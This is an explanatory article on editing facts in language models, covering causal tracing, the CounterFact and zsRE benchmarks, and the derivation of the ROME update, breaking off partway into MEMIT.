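# Editing facts in language models after causal tracing failed to predict where edits work

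## Facts, layers and edits in a language model

Knowledge editing means changing what a trained language model outputs about a particular fact, usually by altering a small part of its weights, the numbers set during training. Many methods first locate the part of the model that holds the fact, then change the weights there. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gave this locate-then-edit recipe its best-known form. It used causal tracing, which measures how much each internal state contributes to a correct answer, to choose a band of layers, and its editing method, ROME, rewrote facts there very reliably. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) then compared tracing and editing one fact at a time and found that tracing did not predict where edits would work. In the 28-layer model studied, ROME achieved 99% of the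 possible gain in the new answer's probability at layer 6, the layer favored by averaged tracing results. It also achieved more than 96% at every other layer tried except the last, although tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere. The puzzle is why an edit away from a fact's apparent location works about as well.

### From a prompt to "Seattle"

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a language model first splits the text into tokens, the units of its vocabulary, which can be whole words or pieces of words. In GPT-J, the open model with six billion weights that Hase and colleagues used, the subject of this sentence is four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The model then gives a probability for every possible next token, with 0.923 for "Seattle".

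Between input and output the model works on vectors, long lists of numbers, one for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 of them, and GPT-2 XL, the smaller OpenAI model on which Meng and colleagues ran most of their tests, has 48. Each layer adds something to each vector:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Since layers add to a vector and never replace it, the vector is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. Whatever layer 5 adds is still there for layer 20 to use, unless something in between cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) set out this way of interpreting a transformer, the network design behind GPT-J and most other language models. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, describes layers that write features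 into small subspaces of the stream, from which later layers read them.

In GPT-style models, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the Space Needle example, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the final token, "of", which contains no information about Seattle until attention moves some there from the subject.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part of the layer) works on one token's vector at a time. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Meng and colleagues, building on earlier work by Mor Geva's group, treat this as a memory in which the intermediate result acts as a key and the second matrix returns the matching value. They hypothesize that MLPs in the middle layers add facts about the Space Needle to the vector at "le",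 the last subject token, and that attention in higher layers copies them to "of". They also conjecture that the model could store a given fact equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers.

The vectors and the MLP outputs are activations, which the model computes afresh for every prompt. The weights are the matrices, which stay the same across prompts. Causal tracing intervenes on activations, whereas editing changes weights, so going from "this state carries the fact" to "these weights store it" requires an inference.

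### The fact as a triple

Researchers who edit language models represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object. If the new object is Paris, the model should complete "The Space Needle is located in" with "Paris". Many differently worded prompts can test the same triple, so success on one of them is weak evidence that the edit worked.

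A triple states a fact in only one direction. Meng and colleagues point out that a ROME user has to make two edits to change both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Hase and colleagues call triples a basic form of factual knowledge and warn that localization and editing may behave differently for other forms.

### Why change the weights at all

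People usually edit a model's facts because some are out of date or wrong, and retraining the whole model to fix a handful of answers is rarely sensible. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, add that full retraining or large-scale fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can also degrade behavior that nobody wanted to change. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, by comparison, takes about two seconds on a single graphics card.

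An operator could also leave the weights alone, keep corrections in an external store, and have the system retrieve the right one when a question calls for it. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) says weight edits attract so much research because they add no overhead when the model runs, appear more principled, and often get near-perfect scores under particular test protocols. But in the paper's experiments, a simple retrieval baseline beat every weight-editing method tested, under every condition, and the weight edits consistently damaged the models' core abilities. This is one set of experiments, but it compares the approaches directly, and on its evidence the practical case for editing weights looks weak.

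Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge and said they did not intend it as a practical method for large-scale training. For that purpose, an edit tests where a fact is stored. If tracing picks out certain weights and changing them changes the fact, that supports the claim that the fact is stored there. The support is weaker if edits elsewhere also work, so the 2023 comparison mattered for more than choosing a layer to edit.

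### What a good edit has to do

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes the aim of model editing as updating specific associations with minimal effect on the model's behavior elsewhere. In practice, researchers check that the model's answer changes, that the change holds when the question is reworded, that answers about similar subjects stay the same, and that the model still writes fluent text.

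A record from CounterFact, the dataset Meng and colleagues built for this purpose, shows the checks together. The edit is meant to change the model's location for Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow.

| Check | Prompt | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Neighborhood | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara, as before |
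| Generation | Gazi University's headquarters is surrounded by | Fluent text that fits Glasgow |

Hase and colleagues turn the first three checks into scores from 0 to 1. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. In an invented example, an edit raises the probability of "Glasgow" from 0.02 to 0.97. That is a rise of 0.95 out of a possible 0.98, so the score is about 0.97. The paraphrase score is the average of the same measure over reworded prompts. In CounterFact, these prompts begin with unrelated text, which should not change the answer.

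The neighborhood score measures how much an edit changes the probability of the new answer on prompts about similar subjects. It is 1 if the probability doesn't change and 0 if it changes as much as it could. If an edit raised the probability of "Glasgow" from 0.02 to 0.12 on a prompt about the Turkish Historical Society, the score would be about 0.90.

Meng and colleagues use similar names for a cruder measure, which can mislead readers who compare numbers across papers. They count the share of cases in which the edit makes the new answer more probable than the old one (or, for neighbors, the share in which the old answer is still more probable). An edit that raises "Glasgow" from 0.01 to 0.40 while "Ankara" drops to 0.30 counts as a full success on this measure, but gets only about 0.39 on the rewrite score of Hase and colleagues. The neighborhood measure also has a ceiling well below 100%,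 because even unedited models make mistakes. Unedited GPT-2 XL passes 78.1% of the neighborhood tests.

Improving an edit's results on one check can worsen them on another. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of GPT-J on each new fact, the new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases and in 96.6% of the paraphrases. On neighboring subjects, the old answer was still more likely in only 10.3% of tests, down from 83.0% before editing. The fine-tuned model had largely learned to give the new answer for all subjects of that type.

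The fluency score measures how varied the word sequences are in text that the edited model writes, and it falls when the text repeats itself. Fine-tuning cut the score from 621.8 to 387.8 in GPT-J. After one such edit, which made the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, the model continued a sentence about his parents by repeating "Frankfurt" over and over. The score can miss subtler problems; volunteers who compared text samples noticed some loss of fluency under ROME that the score had missed. Ren and colleagues also require portability, meaning that the edited model must get the consequences of the new fact right too, for instance when a question uses an alias or reverses the relation.

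### CounterFact and zsRE

Each of CounterFact's 21,919 records takes a true fact from ParaRel, an existing collection with hand-written prompt templates, and replaces its object with a wrong one to which the model initially gives a low probability. The choice of unlikely objects was deliberate, because earlier benchmarks often tested changes that were already likely under the model, which made editing look easier than it is. Each record also has up to ten neighborhood prompts about other subjects that share the original true answer. Meng and colleagues chose these subjects because they lie close to the edited one in the model's internal space, so a careless edit is likely to change the model's answers about them too.

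The other standard dataset, zsRE (for "zero-shot relation extraction"), comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* by Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017), who wanted a reading-comprehension model to extract facts from text by answering questions. They paid crowd workers to write question templates such as "What is x's alma mater?", kept 1,192 good ones covering 120 relations, and filled them in to make more than 30 million examples. Editing researchers later adopted the questions. In a zsRE record, the requested answer is true, for instance that the Panzer 58 entered service in 1958. The record also includes a rewording of the question and an unrelated question drawn at random (in this case, when the Wave Hill walk-off ended).

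Because zsRE facts are true, a model may already have some of them right, and unedited GPT-2 XL answers 22.2% correctly. zsRE also checks for damage with random unrelated questions, which detect it poorly. Across the seven editors Meng and colleagues ran on zsRE, accuracy on these questions stayed between 23.2% and 24.9%, against 24.2% with no edit. One of the seven was single-layer fine-tuning, which lowered GPT-2 XL's neighborhood score on CounterFact from 78.1% to 40.4%. A good zsRE result is therefore weak evidence that an edit left the rest of the model alone.

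### Two statistics

The dispute over tracing is about how well one set of numbers predicts another. A correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1 they lie exactly on a rising line, at −1 exactly on a falling line, and near 0 they have little or no straight-line relationship.

A regression is a formula for predicting an outcome from other quantities. R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for, from 0 to 1. When the formula is a straight line with one numerical predictor, R² equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 means the regression accounts for only 9% of the variation.

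### The sequence of events

- February 2022: Meng and colleagues publish causal tracing together with ROME.
- October 2022: the same group's MEMIT extends the approach to thousands of facts at once.
- January 2023: Hase and colleagues find that, fact by fact, tracing is almost no help in choosing the layer to edit.
- February 2026: Datta and colleagues choose edit layers from gradients instead of tracing.
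- June 2026: *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that tracing and edit success match closely across the layers of one model (a rank correlation of 0.98) and poorly in another (0.33).
- July 2026: *Moir* (2026), a new editing method, still takes its edit layers from causal tracing, in the same month that *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a tool for exploring such methods, shows a rewording of a Space Needle prompt shifting the traced layer from 18 to 14.

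## How causal tracing locates a fact

When GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of", it computes a vector for each of the nine tokens after each of its 28 layers, for a total of 252 vectors. Causal tracing tests which of them the answer "Seattle" depends on. The researcher damages the input until the model no longer gives that answer, restores one internal vector to its undamaged value, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. Meng and colleagues adapted the method from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Jesse Vig's group had already used mediation analysis in 2020 to find neurons that contribute to gender bias in language models. Many later papers call causal tracing, or close variants of it, activation patching.

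### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves every vector. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, in this case the four tokens of "The Space Needle". Embeddings are the vectors that enter the model's first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact, but the model has lost most of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

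The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings. At one token and layer, the researcher replaces the vector with the one saved from the clean run, and the remaining layers compute as usual. If the probability of "Seattle" goes up, the restored vector carried information the answer depends on.

Writing P for the probability of the correct answer in each run, Meng and colleagues define two quantities:

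total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is what the noise costs. The indirect effect is the part of that loss that one restored vector makes good. Hase and colleagues divide one by the other to get a fraction, which is the tracing effect:

tracing effect = [P(restored) − P(corrupted)] / [P(clean) − P(corrupted)]

A tracing effect of 0 means that restoring the vector changed nothing, and 1 means that it brought back all of the original probability. For the Space Needle, the total effect is 0.922. If restoring some vector brought the probability of "Seattle" back up to 0.600 (an invented number), the indirect effect would be 0.599 and the tracing effect about 0.65. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect makes facts comparable. Otherwise, a fact to which the model gives a probability of only 0.20 would look weakly located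 just because it had little probability to lose.

Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. Some effects are uninformative. For example, restoring the last layer's vector at the last token always fully recovers the answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector. Hase and colleagues trace only the outputs of MLP layers, and they reduce the grid to a single curve by taking the largest effect at any token in each layer.

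Causal tracing finds states that are enough to restore an answer when many other states are damaged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) also describes the reverse experiment, ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros or its average over a dataset to see whether the behavior breaks. The two methods can give different results. If two layers each supplied the same fact, erasing one might have no effect, while restoring either one might do a lot to bring the answer back.

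### Averages over 1,000 facts

Meng and colleagues ran the procedure on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. To find them, they had the model continue prompts built from CounterFact and kept the cases in which it named the right object before any other capitalized word. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings, and they repeated each trace with ten different noise samples. The right answer's average probability was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

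Two groups of states had large effects. One is in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model is about to produce its answer there. The other is in the middle layers at the last subject token ("le" in the Space Needle example), well before the end of the prompt. The table gives the average gain over the corrupted run at each peak.

| What the run restores | Where | Average gain (percentage points) |
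|---|---|---|
| One whole vector | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Ten adjacent MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Ten adjacent attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | about 8.0 |

So restoring a single vector, out of hundreds, recovers nearly half of the probability lost to the noise. The paper's appendix gives a probability of 15.0% after this restoration, a gain of about 6.5 points, so the two passages don't quite agree. Meng and colleagues count layers from 0, which makes layer 15 the sixteenth. Hase and colleagues count from 1, so their number for the same layer is one higher.

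Unlike the other three rows of the table, the first measures the effect of restoring a running total, the vector after layer 15, which includes everything the first sixteen layers added. Its large effect shows that by this point the vector at the last subject token contains much of what the model needs for the answer, but not which layers put it there. To find that out, Meng and colleagues restored only what the MLPs added, or only what attention added. Restoring the output of a single MLP or a single attention layer generally had a negligible effect. They took this as a sign that the decisive information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten neighboring outputs at a time. The figures of 6.6 for MLPs and 1.6 for attention, the main evidence that MLPs add this information at the subject, therefore describe stretches of ten layers out of 48.

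Meng and colleagues also found strong MLP effects at the last subject token in GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, though the peak layers differed from model to model. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first layers at that token mattered more than in GPT-2 XL.

### Cutting the MLPs out of the path

A restored vector may already contain the fact, or it may contain only a clean version of the subject's name, which later layers use to look the fact up. To tell these apart, Meng and colleagues recorded what each MLP adds at the subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored a clean vector as before but held the MLP outputs at that token to the recorded values, so that the MLPs could not respond to the restored vector. The clean vector still travels up the residual stream, and attention can still copy it elsewhere.

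With the MLPs frozen in this way, restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer brought the answer back, while restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing the attention layers instead produced no such change. A clean early vector probably contains the name "Space Needle" but nothing yet about Seattle, and MLPs in the middle layers probably add that information. Restoring a later vector would then work without those MLPs because it already contains the information.

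I think this is the best evidence in the paper for the role of MLPs, because it depends less on the choice of a ten-layer window.

The same group repeated the tracing on GPT-J with 501 facts in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022). The gap between the normal trace and the trace with frozen MLPs was large in the early layers and shrank after layer 8. Freezing attention did not shift the curve, even though attention in the earliest layers had shown a strong effect of its own, which the paper attributes to the model assembling a name from several tokens. The group chose layers 3 to 8, where the gap was widest, as the range for MEMIT to edit. Hase and colleagues count from 1, so they call the same range layers 4 to 9.

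### The three-part hypothesis

Meng and colleagues concluded from these results that a model recalls a fact in the MLP modules at specific middle layers, while processing the last token of the subject. In their account, attention in the higher layers then only has to copy the result to the end of the prompt.

The measurements behind this hypothesis are averages over many facts, made with one kind of noise and one window size. Changing any of these changes the results to some degree.

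### Noise, or a different subject

Meng and colleagues tried several kinds of noise. When they cut its standard deviation to a third, the total effect became very small, leaving almost nothing for a restored vector to recover. Noise drawn from a uniform distribution or matched to the spread of the embeddings gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace. Corrupting an extra token after the subject made little difference. They concluded that the method is robust, provided the noise is strong enough.

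Causal tracing is sensitive to the strength of the noise. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, noise only slightly weaker than ROME's can let the model recover the correct answer. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues give 0.025, chosen to match the size of the model's embeddings, while Hase and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.094, nearly four times as much.

A researcher can also corrupt the prompt by swapping the subject for another one instead of adding noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The swapped prompt is an ordinary sentence with a different answer, and the researcher restores states from the original run to see which ones bring back "Paris".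 When Zhang and Nanda restored five adjacent MLP layers at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL, they saw the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was barely noticeable with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with swapped subjects.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, so that parts of it stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which the small version of GPT-2 completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Earlier work had identified the attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that copy the right name. On normal sentences, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the researchers added noise to the second "John", the heads spread their attention over both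 names, 0.26 and 0.21. When the researchers swapped the name instead, the heads behaved normally, with the two people's roles reversed. Restoring the heads that steer these name-copying heads recovered the answer completely after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

They call this tentative, and it concerns attention heads, not the MLPs at issue in factual recall. They also decline to call the noise results illusory. The contrast was reversed on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, where swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. Part of the difference may come from what each method removes. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for a temple in Kyoto still gives the model a famous building in a city, so tracing can only pick up what distinguishes one building from the other. Noise removes the type of subject as well as its identity, and restoring a middle layer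 may bring back both.

The choice of measure matters too, particularly for the claim about the last subject token. Instead of the answer's probability, Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for the other prompt's answer. They added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided them by the effects at the middle subject tokens:

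| Corruption | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

The last subject token has the largest effect in three of the four combinations of corruption method and metric. The exception is noise with logit difference, where the middle subject tokens have a larger effect. One general objection to using probability as the metric is that it can't reveal components that work against the right answer, because if corruption has already pushed that answer's probability close to zero, nothing can push it much lower.

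### Restoring several layers at once

Restoring a single MLP output has so little effect that nearly all the results above come from restoring a window of neighboring layers together. To test what the window contributes, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring neighboring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL together with the sum of their individual effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, joint restoration gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects. Restoring one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15.

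Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons why restoring a block of layers can have a larger effect than restoring single layers. Restoring a whole block may keep corrupted information from passing between the layers inside it, which restoring one layer cannot do. Or the layers may jointly perform some step that none of them performs alone. Either way, the effect is measured for the whole block, so a peak "at layer 17" in a ten-layer trace means that restoring layers 13 to 22 together has a large effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and widening the window only if those effects are small.

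Restoring a window of layers also moves the peaks, as Hase and colleagues show for GPT-J. A ten-layer window covers more than a third of that model, and it is cut short near the first and last layers. The window for layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, but the window for layer 1 covers only about half as many. Since effects grow with the number of restored layers, layer 5 has an advantage over layers 1 to 4 that is unrelated to where the fact is. With smaller windows, the cluster of facts that peaked at layer 5 moves towards layer 1, and a similar cluster at layer 24 moves towards layer 28.

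### One fact at a time

An average over 1,000 facts can have a clear peak even if many individual facts do not share it. Some of Meng and colleagues' results suggest that this happened here. When they chose the best layer at the last subject token separately for each fact, restoring that one vector raised the average probability to 19.5%, well above what any fixed layer achieved.

Their appendix also shows facts for which the last subject token is not decisive. For "Windows Media Player", restoring states at "Windows" brings back the manufacturer, Microsoft. The model's prediction of where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters depends on "Mitsubishi", and its prediction of where Madame de Montesson died depends mostly on "Madame". In another case no part of a musician's name had much effect, and the model seemed to guess that the musician played the piano from the word "performing" in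 the prompt rather than recall a stored fact about the person.

Hase and colleagues started from the variation between facts. They took about a tenth of CounterFact, kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, and recorded the layer where each fact's tracing curve peaks, using a window of five. Many peaked outside the edited range of layers 4 to 9, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. A window of five is clipped below layer 3, so some of the early peaks could be the edge effect just described, and the same facts might peak inside the edited range with a window of ten. The peaks at layers 16 to 20 are better evidence that some facts peak outside that range, because they are far from either end of the model and clipping can't explain them.

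Most of the curves are also broad. Hase and colleagues call a fact concentrated if, apart from the peak, no more than three layers reach half of the peak's effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. The criterion is somewhat harsh, because with five-layer windows, even a fact that depended on a single layer would show an effect in all five windows containing that layer. Still, for most facts, "the layer where the fact is" refers only to the peak of a broad curve.

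The peak can move even when the fact stays the same. *KnowledgeDebugger* traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three prompts, all of which the model completes with "Paris":

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

If the trace located a stored fact, rewording the question should not shift that location by eight layers. In the Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the top ten next words at layer 2 or 3, far below the traced layers of 14 and 18, when the tool converted the model's intermediate vectors into their most likely next words. The paper attributes this to a simple association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because the early "Seattle" disappeared when the prompt no longer ended in "downtown". A correct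 completion can therefore depend on the prompt's wording as well as its subject, and a trace of the prompt mixes the two.

These are a few hand-picked examples from a paper written to demonstrate a tool, and the paper says the variability needs closer study. It also reports that the traces tended to land in a similar region of the model. That fits the other evidence reasonably well. Tracing gives a usable answer about a broad band of layers when results are averaged over facts and wordings, but its answer about the single layer for a particular fact is unstable.

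## How ROME and MEMIT write a new fact into the weights

Causal tracing pointed Meng and colleagues to a band of middle layers and to the last token of the subject's name. Based on this result, ROME changes only one matrix, which in GPT-2 XL is the second weight matrix of the MLP at layer 18. The edit requires a key that represents the subject, a value that leads the model to the new answer, and a formula for changing the matrix so that it returns the value when given the key.

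### The matrix as a memory

Let k be the MLP's intermediate result at a token and W the MLP's second matrix. The layer adds Wk to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 entries and Wk has 1,600, so W contains about ten million numbers. Meng and colleagues treat W as a linear associative memory, a single matrix that can approximately store many pairs of keys and values. Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson published this idea in 1972. ROME uses the whole vector k as the key, whereas Geva's group had looked for memories in individual neurons.

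Put all the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. W is a good memory if WK is close to V. The W with the smallest total squared error satisfies

WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

C is a square table of how strongly each pair of key entries occurs together across the stored keys. Nobody knows which keys training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated C by running Wikipedia articles through the model and recording k at 100,000 tokens of every kind, not only names.

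### Solving for the update

ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that returns v* exactly when it receives k*, and that otherwise keeps the memory's squared error as small as possible:

minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*

The usual way to minimize something under a constraint is to add a Lagrange multiplier, in this case a vector Λ with one entry for each entry of v*. Setting the derivative to zero gives

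ŴC = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ

Since VKᵀ equals WC, subtracting WC from both sides leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ. Multiplying by the inverse of C then gives the ROME update:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint Ŵk* = v* determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between what the matrix should return for k* and what it returns now, and the denominator is a single number. The change to W is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing. In GPT-2 XL, 8,000 numbers determine the change to all ten million weights in W.

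This derivation assumes that training left W at the least-squares optimum, a strong assumption for a real network, but the formula doesn't depend on it. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, derive the same formula by keeping the matrix's outputs for existing keys as close as possible to what they were before the edit, under the same constraint on k*.

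The formula also gives the effect of the edit on any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + Λ × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk)

The last factor is a number that measures the overlap between k and the edited key. If it is zero, the output for k doesn't change. C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common among the stored keys, so the edit affects outputs less along those directions. The overall scale of C cancels between Λ and C⁻¹.

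### A worked example

A memory with two-dimensional keys and W equal to the identity matrix returns every key unchanged. If it holds the keys (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), then C = [[2,1],[1,2]]. The edit should make k* = (1,0) return v* = (0,1).

- The inverse of C is ⅓ × [[2,−1],[−1,2]], so C⁻¹k* = (2/3, −1/3).
- The gap is v* − Wk* = (0,1) − (1,0) = (−1,1).
- The denominator is (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* = 2/3, so Λ = (−1.5, 1.5).
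- The change to the matrix is Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ = [[−1,0.5],[1,−0.5]].
- The new matrix is Ŵ = [[0,0.5],[1,0.5]].

The last column of the table gives the result of a cruder edit that also makes k* return v* but treats C as the identity matrix. This edit changes the weight matrix to [[0,0],[1,1]].

| Input | Output before | Output after ROME | Output after the cruder edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0), the edited key | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
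| (0,1), a stored key | (0,1) | (0.5,0.5) | (0,1) |
| (1,1), a stored key | (1,1) | (0.5,1.5) | (0,2) |
| (1,2), not stored | (1,2) | (1,2) | (0,3) |

Both edits insert the new pair. ROME changes the output for the input (0,1), which the cruder edit does not, but it does less damage overall. The squared changes in the outputs for the two other stored keys add up to 1 under ROME and 2 under the cruder edit. ROME leaves the output for the input (1,2) unchanged because that input's overlap with the edited key is 2/3 − 2/3 = 0.

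ROME limits the total disturbance but does not guarantee that any particular key is little affected. In a real model, keys that resemble the edited one are most at risk, which is why CounterFact tests neighboring subjects.

### Choosing the key

The key for the Space Needle is the vector k that the MLP computes at "le", the last subject token. That vector depends partly on the text before the name, so Meng and colleagues have the model generate short random prefixes for the subject and average the resulting vectors. Their main text describes 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, but the appendix describes 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The details seem to matter little. Without any prefix, ROME's combined score on CounterFact was 86.1 instead of 89.2, and using longer or more prefixes barely changed the score.

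Text after the subject cannot affect the key, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", the words that express the relation come after the subject, so the edited matrix receives much the same key whether the prompt is about the Space Needle's city, height or architect. The edit therefore changes what this layer adds for the subject in general, and later layers have to select the part relevant to the prompt.

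The key also ties the edit to the wording of the name. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports tests of such edits, mostly in GPT-2. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower", and in one sample it then added that the tower was in Rome. An edit that changed Jeff Bezos's mother tongue to French worked whenever his name appeared, but when the prompt said "the founder of Amazon" the model answered Spanish. An edit about "cheese" had no effect on "fromage", though it did affect some other cheeses. The post warns that these results vary with the prompt and the choice of edit. Most of them are still expected from the formula, because a prompt without the name never produces its key, and a name with a similar key gets part of the change.

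### Choosing the value

ROME finds v* by gradient descent, with the model's weights frozen. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector, lets the remaining layers run, and adjusts the vector to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = −log P(new answer) + penalty for changing what the subject is

The first term is an average over copies of the prompt with the random prefixes in front. The second uses a prompt of the form "Space Needle is a" and measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the next word and those it made before the edit. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Without this term, gradient descent could make "Paris" likely by making the model treat the Space Needle as something else that belongs in Paris, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift. The search takes at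 most 20 steps.

The penalty reduces essence drift but does not always prevent it. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, GPT-2 XL sometimes wrote about the game as if it were a standard part of Microsoft Office, while GPT-J still described it as a game. The penalty's weight in the loss is 100 in the ROME paper but 0.0625 in the MEMIT paper's settings for ROME on GPT-J.

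ROME uses gradient descent only to find v*, a vector of 1,600 numbers. It then applies the formula once to update the weights.

### Where tracing enters

The update formula does not use causal tracing results, and ROME does not run a trace on the fact it edits. One can apply the same update at any layer by estimating C, recording a key and searching for a value there. Once the edit position is fixed at the last subject token, tracing affects only the choice of layer, which is the same for every fact.

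For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues chose layer 18 because it lies at the center of the MLPs' average tracing effect. The test with frozen MLPs also suggests that around this layer, MLP outputs stop helping the model look up the fact and begin to contain it. Gupta and colleagues list the setting as layer 17, which is probably the same layer numbered differently. For GPT-J, the default is layer 5, which Hase and colleagues count as layer 6.

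Editing also differs from tracing in that ROME can insert any vector that gradient descent finds to work, whereas tracing restores the vector that the model normally computes at that layer. In the traces of GPT-2 XL, restoring the clean output of a single MLP had almost no effect on the answer, but a ROME edit to a single MLP changes the answer nearly every time. A successful edit shows that later layers will use a fact if this layer supplies it, but not that this layer normally does so.

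### ROME on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues tested single edits to GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records. The main competing method was constrained fine-tuning, which trains the second MLP matrix of one layer on the new fact and limits how much each weight can change. Another method, MEND, trains a separate network to compute the weight changes. The first three columns below use the cruder measure described earlier, the share of tests passed. The combined score is their harmonic mean, an average that drops sharply if any one value is low.

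| Method | Rewrite | Paraphrase | Neighborhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

All four methods get the model to produce the new answer to the prompt they trained on, but plain fine-tuning also changes its answers about neighboring subjects, as it did in GPT-J, and constrained fine-tuning often fails on paraphrases. ROME loses only 2.7 points on the neighborhood tests and still passes nearly all the paraphrases. On GPT-J, over 2,000 records, it scored 91.5 against 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning, and it was also well ahead in the two smaller GPT-2 models tested. When 15 volunteers compared generated texts, they were 1.8 times as likely to find ROME's more consistent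 with the inserted fact.

The advantage was smaller on zsRE. ROME made the requested answer the model's top prediction in 99.8% of cases, but it scored lower on paraphrases than two editing networks that Meng and colleagues had trained on zsRE data. When they trained the same kinds of network on CounterFact, the networks did very badly on neighboring subjects, with MEND passing only 5.5% of the neighborhood tests.

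### From one fact to thousands

ROME changes one fact at a time, so making 10,000 changes means running it 10,000 times on the same model. MEMIT computes one update for the whole batch. Meng and colleagues dropped ROME's exact constraint and solved for the matrix with the smallest total squared error across the old and new key-value pairs.

Let K₁ hold the new keys and M₁ the values that they should return, and let C₀ be the table for the old keys. The same least-squares condition, written for old and new pairs together, gives the change Δ to the matrix:

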